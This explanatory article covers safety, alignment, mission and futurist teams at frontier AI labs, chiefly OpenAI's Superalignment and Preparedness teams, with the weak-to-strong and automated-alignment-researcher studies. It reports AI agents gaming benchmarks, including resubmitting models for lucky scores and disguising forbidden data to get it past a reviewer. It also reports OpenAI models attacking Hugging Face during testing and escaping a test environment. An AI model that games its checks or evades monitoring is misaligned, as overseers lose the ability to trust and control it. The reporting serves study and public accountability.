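# Mission, alignment and futurist roles in frontier AI labs, and how they are reorganised

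## What these roles are and where they sit in a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at the limit of what anyone can build at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of their employees train models, turn them into products or sell them. A smaller group looks further ahead. Some try to make future systems do what people intend, or test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Others study how AI will affect governments and workers, or whether the company is keeping to its founding mission. Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI closed, merged or renamed most of the teams it had set up for this work, and the company and its critics still disagree about how much changed in practice.

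OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter restated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. It also argued that it had to build leading systems itself, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. As a result, the people who build the models and the people who worry about them work in the same company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated the mission in April 2026, and in *Our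 principles* (Altman, 2026) he expects periods when labs will have to solve serious safety or social problems with governments before going further. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar whom Fortune quotes, objects that the formal mission no longer mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for it.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public-benefit corporation. In this American company form, directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The law lets the directors decide how much to spend on this purpose and which teams to create.

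Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023. Google DeepMind is therefore part of a listed corporation, and management decides how far it must follow its founding aims.

### From training plan to launch

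In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model stronger than any its lab has released passes through three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by customers). People in forward-looking roles get involved at different stages, and some never work with the model.

A lab begins work on a model by planning its data, computing power and training methods. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. When that plan is made, they should have methods to offer, such as a way to reward honest answers or a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The managers of the training run decide whether to adopt these methods. Alignment researchers cannot halt the run, although the company's leaders can make alignment evidence a condition for continuing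 it.

OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, had reached a dangerous level of hacking skill. A lab can therefore stop work long before launch, but it is less clear which role brought about this stop. When The Next Web published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra.

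Once the imaginary model can do useful work, preparedness staff test whether it has capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They also assess which safeguards it would need before anyone uses it. They produce test results and a judgement based on them. OpenAI announced a team for this in 2023, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Under its rulebook for such risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compile the results into a report. A second report sets out the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. On paper, a launch has to wait for this work, but preparedness staff have no power to refuse it.

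Safety systems is OpenAI's name for the teams that make current models safe to release. They work out what must change in a model, and in the product around it, before the public gets it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they build filters and monitors. Neighbouring platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how the model behaves in use and take action against customers who break the rules, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the Paris AI summit. These teams can cut off a customer on any working day, but they cannot hold back a release by themselves. Safety systems also overlaps with preparedness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the work of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems from 2024 to 2026, included the preparedness tests.

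The reports then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a different form of release. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may do so without the group, which has no right to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was one of its four leaders and its job was to make recommendations. Some months later, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. If the model is released, the company publishes a safety report with it,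 called a system card.

Four other roles are outside this line. Policy researchers ask what laws, standards or public measures a model of this kind calls for, and they write papers, memos and advice to governments. In its charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less technical research over time, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. Readiness staff ask more broadly whether the company, governments and society could handle AGI if it arrived. They typically write assessments of what is missing for executives, the board or officials.

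A mission role concerns the company itself. Its holder asks whether the lab's conduct and public message fit its stated purpose, and works through talks, internal memos and arguments in meetings. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team explained the mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and was meant to keep internal operations consistent with the mission. A futurist role concerns how AI may change the world rather than any particular model, and its holder produces essays, scenarios or speeches. In July 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a new Strategic Futures team. According to *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, and the team's work ranges from proposals for legislators to AI's effect on the labour market. That makes it closer to policy research than its name implies.

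The launch procedure in the Preparedness Framework gives no role to policy research, readiness, mission or futurist staff, and does not require anyone to consult them. They can still persuade the chief executive, and a trusted adviser may well change a launch that way.

| Role | Question | Typical product | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | How do we make a model pursue what people intend? | Training method, monitor, paper | No, unless leaders make its evidence a condition |
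| Preparedness | Could this model enable severe harm? | Test results, required safeguards | Not alone, though the rules call for its report |
| Safety systems | What makes this model safe to release? | Refusal training, filters, monitoring | Not alone |
| Policy research | What rules and public measures are needed? | Paper, memo, advice to government | No |
| Readiness | Could the company and society handle AGI? | Assessment, briefing | No |
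| Mission role | Does the company act on its stated purpose? | Talk, internal memo | No |
| Futurist role | How may AI change the world? | Essay, scenario, speech | No |

### Resources, access and veto

An outsider can learn little from a job title about what its holder can do. It helps to ask separately what resources the holder has, whether they have access to decisions, and whether they have a veto.

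Resources are staff, money, time and, in an AI lab, computing power. Safety work competes with training for the same chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring of training at roughly 20% of computing power. OpenAI had not been running that monitoring on the model that escaped from its test environment, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A team can have ample resources and still have no say over products. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI smarter than people, but the promise did not give the team the right to delay a release.

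Access means seeing the model, the test results and the plans early enough to influence them. It was the company's main argument for putting safety staff under a research executive in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and so has less leverage to delay a product. These claims are compatible, since a safety researcher who joins the planning early may prevent more problems than an inspector who arrives at the end, but may also find it harder to tell the boss that the model shouldn't be released.

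A veto is the power to stop a launch against the wishes of the people who want it. At OpenAI, only the chief executive (or the person designated) and the board have that power on paper. The Safety Advisory Group has excellent access but no veto, and it depends on the executives it advises, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chair has the final say within the group. Staff without a veto can still slow a launch by finding a problem that nobody wants to be responsible for ignoring. It is hard to know from outside how often this happens, because companies rarely announce such delays.

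### Four kinds of change

News reports tend to use "disbanded" for almost any reorganisation. Strictly, disbanding a unit ends it, whatever happens to its staff. Merging puts separate units under one head, and the staff may keep doing the same work. Reassigning staff moves them to other teams or tasks, which can leave the old unit in place with fewer people. Renaming a post changes its title and may or may not change its duties.

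A company often makes several of these changes at once. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had ended the unit, moved its seven employees to other teams and given their leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. The July reorganisation was a merger in which safety teams began to report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to Vice President of Research and Safety, but safety systems kept its own head, with Saachi Jain filling the post on an interim basis.

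Preparedness shows why the distinction matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. A spokesperson told The Next Web that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different subjects, but they dispute whether a unit still exists around those people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, lists a Head of Preparedness beside the Head of Safety Systems among the officers who may propose amendments. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, has since moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, and the spokesperson's statement named no successor. If there is none, the change is close to a merger into safety systems, even if the name survives.

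None of the teams had a formal veto, but these changes could still take away staff working on a common task, early access to decisions, or a single person responsible for the whole subject.

### OpenAI's changes, 2023 to 2026

Many of the dates come from OpenAI's announcements. The main sources for departures and closures are The Next Web, Platformer, Hetzner's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024), and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

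- July 2023: OpenAI announces Superalignment.
- October 2023: OpenAI announces the Preparedness team.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who lead Superalignment, resign; OpenAI dissolves the team.
- 28 May 2024: The board forms the Safety and Security Committee.
- September 2024: The committee becomes an independent oversight body.
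- 25 September 2024: Altman announces the Mission Alignment team under Achiam.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness, resigns; OpenAI closes the team.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues the second version of the Preparedness Framework.
- February 2026: Scandinaro takes over Preparedness.
- February 2026: News breaks that OpenAI has disbanded Mission Alignment; Achiam becomes chief futurist.
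- 6 July 2026: Ball joins to lead Strategic Futures.
- July 2026: Achiam announces his departure.
- 10 July 2026: Wired reports that Heidecke is leaving and that safety teams now report to Glaese.
- End of July 2026: OpenAI divides Preparedness work by subject; it denies having disbanded the team.
- August 2026: The Financial Times reports that Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, has left.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI says it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

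## Superalignment: a research team with its own computing budget

Superalignment was the first team on that timeline and had the most distant target. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI chose this target over the lower bar of AGI because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop. It believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

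Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports Leike's tweet that most of the earlier alignment team had joined. Superalignment was therefore partly an existing group with a new name and a promise of more computing power. Other staff remained responsible for ChatGPT's safety and for problems such as misuse and disinformation.

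At the time, OpenAI aligned its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued that people could not do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, and that its existing techniques would not carry over to superintelligence.

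### A plan to automate the research

OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The company would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step. The plan was attractive because people would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, whose work they could still hope to check.

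The team would first need a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to judge. It proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. It also proposed studying how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them.

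The last two steps matter because an automated researcher with hidden faults could pass those faults on to every system it helped align. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

In another footnote, OpenAI defined solving the problem to include providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. OpenAI did not guarantee this outcome, but hoped that if it fell short of very high confidence, its findings would at least help others plan.

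### What the 20% covered

At the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Compute is computing power, which for an AI lab mostly means time on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs).

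The words "to date" in the second version tie the amount to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though some readers took that version to mean a fifth of everything the company would own over four years. OpenAI also did not promise all of the 20% to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company towards the total.

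The value of such a promise depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by mid-2023, used that much in the first year, and then tripled its total every year. Suppose also that the pledge reserved 20 of the original units for all four years and the Superalignment team received all of them. The team would start with 20% of the company's compute, but its share would fall to 6.7% (20 of 300 units) in the second year and 0.7% (20 of 2,700) by the fourth.

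Even this reading may be too generous. Kahn's investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these readings to the same imaginary company.

| Year | Company total (units) | Team gets 20 units a year | Team gets 5 units a year | Team gets 1 unit a year, then 17 |
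|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The tripling is only an assumption, but any fast growth produces the same pattern. A fifth of all compute as the company grew would have been 800 units, ten times the amount in the table's highest column. Still, the amount was large for a research group in 2023, and Leike wrote at the time that 20% of compute "is not a small amount".

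### Weak-to-strong generalization

In the team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues looked for a way to study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed. Their example is an AI assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person can't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so any training signal from that person will contain mistakes. The researchers used a small AI model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman system, then tested how much the large model could learn from a less capable supervisor.

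The researchers hoped that the large model had already gained most of what it needed from its earlier training on text, so the supervisor would only have to point it to the right task. But the large model might also learn to copy its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
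2. Train a large model on those labels, errors and all. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best one could expect from it.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one and 85% after learning from correct answers. The PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60) = 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it did with correct answers. If the large model's scores were 63% and 65% instead, the PGR would still be 0.6, so the figure does not show how wide the gap was.

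Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, a set of chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer. In nearly every case the large model outperformed its supervisor.

Language tasks gave the best results. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to reward the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. The change worked mainly because the large model copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. It helped most when the two models were far apart in ability, and in some other cases it made results slightly worse.

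In chess, the smallest supervisors were of almost no use to much larger models. Results improved substantially with bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which trains the next. This is close to the logic of the Superalignment plan, where each aligned system helps to align its successor. But bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks in early trials and none on predicting people's preferences.

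Ordinary training did worst on that last task, with a PGR of roughly 10%. This result matters more than the language results because RLHF relies on a model that predicts human preferences. Further training on the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and described their methods as proofs of concept.

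They also gave two reasons why their setup might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do most of these tasks, whereas no human text would contain superhuman knowledge. The paper measures a strong model's accuracy after training on poor labels. It doesn't test a strong model that works against its supervisor, so it is narrower than Kahn's description of it as an experiment in getting a weaker model to "control" a stronger one.

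Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors in classification tasks. The strong model can make up for some of the weak model's mistakes, but the bounds depend on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They also imply that too much training on weak labels does harm. Burns and colleagues had already seen this when the gap between the models was large, as the strong model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell.

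### The resignations of May 2024

When Sutskever resigned, he had not worked with the team for about six months. As a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and after the staff revolted he wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal. Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. According to some reports, Sutskever then led Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it.

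Ilya Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 without criticising the company. According to Fortune (2024), he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

Leike also resigned that week. His last day was Thursday, and on Friday he explained why on X. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time, CNN (2024) reported, until they "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models, and named security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact among the neglected subjects. Goldman (2024) quotes the end of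 the thread, where he asked the remaining employees to "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that Superalignment would no longer be a separate team. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the change had begun "weeks ago", which would mean the company started to break up the team before its leaders resigned. Kahn instead reports that after Leike left, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The two accounts can both be true if managers moved the work before they told everyone that the team was finished.

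John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, seemed to be taking over the team, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running account on an internet forum. But he left less than three months later, Fortune (2024) reported in August. Researchers could continue individual projects in their new groups, but OpenAI had by then lost the apparent successor as well as the team's two founders, who had designed the four-year programme.

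Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes their note as an attempt to reaffirm the company's commitment to safety. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, then listed OpenAI's earlier safety work, including its efforts to release GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework. They accepted that safety requirements might delay future releases, and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales".

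They did not mention the 20% pledge or Leike's trouble getting compute. Kahn read their note as a shift from theory about future models to testing models in development. That contrast does not fit Superalignment very well, since its main paper consisted of experiments on existing models. The team differed from others in the problem it wanted those experiments to solve.

### Whether the team got its compute

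Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and its share never came near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers who needed more between budget rounds could request extra "flex" compute, but the sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

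The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages began. Five said access got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. They also thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the shortages did begin that summer, the loss of Sutskever's influence cannot have been the main cause.

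All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They were also close to the team, and researchers in any lab tend to think they need more chips. But several people gave the same account, and Leike had complained in public under his own name. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn, so his report has no company figure to compare with theirs. Two years later, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware.

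If that is right, in its first year the team got a tenth or less of the compute that the plainest reading of the pledge implied. OpenAI could have said that most of the compute was still to come, since the pledge covered four years, but that defence became much weaker when it closed the team after ten months. It could also have said that other teams' alignment work counted, but it would then have had to show how much compute those teams had used on superintelligence.

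The episode also shows why a promised computing budget gives a team less security than it seems to. The team had no chips of its own and depended each quarter on executives who also had products to train and run. Kahn's source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which is plausible because its plan relied on vast amounts of computing power.

### The automated researcher, two years later

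After the team ended, Leike took up its idea again at Anthropic, where he worked with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the main contributors to the 2023 paper. In April 2026 they and three colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), which tested automated researchers on the old team's problem. They gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR between two small open models. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results in a common forum.

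Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to new subjects, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second method they tried worked in mathematics but made coding results worse.

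When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was to blame. The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one skipped the weak teacher after finding that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Anthropic disqualified such entries and warned that the results did not mean its models were "general-purpose alignment scientists", because it had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

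In August 2026 a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), went beyond this one score to cover ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, wrote training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Their score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's score on a deception test from 40% to 70% would close half the gap.

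The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also helped on a test they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

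The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which tends to overstate performance because the measurements are noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities. Researchers at a leading lab, with more time and a chance to revise, might have done better. The cost difference is harder to discount, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150.

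Cheating was rarer here. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Others disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewing system. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts but note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment comes closest to the 2023 plan of having an aligned model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released, using only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its winning solution.

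These studies fulfil part of what OpenAI set out to do. AI agents can now do a kind of alignment research at least as well as experienced people, and at low cost, if someone has already defined the failure and built a reliable test for it. The 2023 plan was mainly about cases where people cannot judge the result. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during days of independent work by a model, so each experiment would take far longer than the half-hour training runs in their study.

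Automated alignment research could also fail while appearing to succeed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers an AI researcher that makes mistakes without trying to sabotage its work. Alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to check, where both the agents and their human supervisors could miss the same systematic errors. Developers would then trust a system that they had failed to align. OpenAI's 2023 definition of success is vulnerable to this because a case can convince the research community and still be wrong. The two Anthropic studies avoid much of the problem by relying on measurable outcomes, but they leave open how to handle the tasks that are harder to check. OpenAI's four-year deadline falls in July 2027.

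## Preparedness: from risk tests to the decision to launch

OpenAI's Superalignment team prepared for AI that nobody had built yet. In October 2023, three months after announcing that team, OpenAI announced another, called Preparedness, to test whether any of the models it was already building could help cause a catastrophe. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. Unlike Superalignment, Preparedness was not promised a fifth of the company's computing power, but it had a written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, that tied its test results to decisions about training and release.

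### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The company would track four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to gather resources and copy itself without help. Each had four levels, from low to critical. A model rated medium for persuasion, for example, could write as convincingly as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while one rated critical could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

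The Preparedness team would give each model two grades in every category. The first measured the worst anyone could do with the model before OpenAI added safeguards, so the team would also test versions trained further for the particular misuse. The second grade came from the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its second grade was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

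Besides testing finished models, the team would repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. It would also forecast when a model might reach the next risk level and look for dangers missing from the list. Every month it would report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. If a danger was growing fast, it could ask the advisory group for an urgent decision.

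It could not make that decision itself. The group's chair would assess the evidence and send a recommendation to the chief executive, whom the board could overrule. OpenAI illustrated this with an imaginary case in which the team discovers a better way of prompting a model and realises that the next one will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and the company does not continue training until its safeguards bring the risk down to high. Outside auditors check the result. The six months matter because a company needs time to tighten its security.

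### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The second version is longer and more technical, and OpenAI rewrote most of the rules.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
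| Condition for further development | Risk with safeguards is high or lower | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Reports | Monthly, to advisory group, leaders and board | Two for each model that needs them, to the advisory group |
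| Outside checks | Independent audits of the grades | Outside tests where OpenAI finds them warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Lower priority |
| Duties for a Preparedness team | Yes | None by name |

The new condition for release matters most. OpenAI dropped the second grade because it decided the method behind it was flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test because it won't answer, so its score is little evidence of whether a determined user could get round the refusal. Staff now assess each safeguard separately, for instance by having experts try to break it.

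That method is better, but it removes the fixed limit. Although "medium" was vague, a tester could have reported that a model had exceeded it. Now the advisory group decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, promised stronger requirements on this point. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better organised than the old one but "underspecified", because OpenAI generally did not state how certain it had to be that a safeguard would work.

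To be on the new list, a risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI now defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff must be able to measure the risk, and it must be one that the tools available in 2021 did not already pose. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI made self-improvement, previously part of model autonomy, its own category. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, along with a model's ability to copy itself or to underperform deliberately in tests.

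OpenAI removed persuasion from both lists, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed a response from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed back to the critical level of 2023 and argued that a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their interests would be dangerous whatever society did.

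OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds, making the critical level easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology and chemistry. In 2023, a model could qualify as critical in cybersecurity by being able to attack unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 definition changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". In biology and chemistry, a model that could help anyone create a known weapon would have been critical in 2023, but the 2025 definition omits that condition.

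Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. His main example, quoted in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI and capitalism, was the promise to test versions of a model with extra training in dangerous subjects. The 2025 text mentions such training only as something to consider, for instance if OpenAI plans to let others download the model. This weakens the tests most when OpenAI has not foreseen that a determined attacker could retrain a model.

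OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the competitor did.

### How a test result becomes a decision

Under the 2025 version, a model goes through these steps:

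1. **Coverage.** OpenAI decides whether the rules apply. They cover every frontier model it plans to release, and also powerful agents that only its own staff use. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
2. **Tests.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available. They treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.
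3. **Capabilities report.** The advisory group reads the results and determines whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
4. **Safeguards report.** For a model over a threshold, staff list each way it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain.
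5. **Recommendation and decision.** The group advises, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can step in afterwards.

Whether OpenAI classifies a model as frontier can affect whether it publishes a safety report. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model was not frontier. Weeks earlier, as Obsolete points out, it had released a research tool that it did classify as frontier, but published the safety report only later. OpenAI also decides how much time is available for testing. The Financial Times reported, also in April, that this had fallen from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous".

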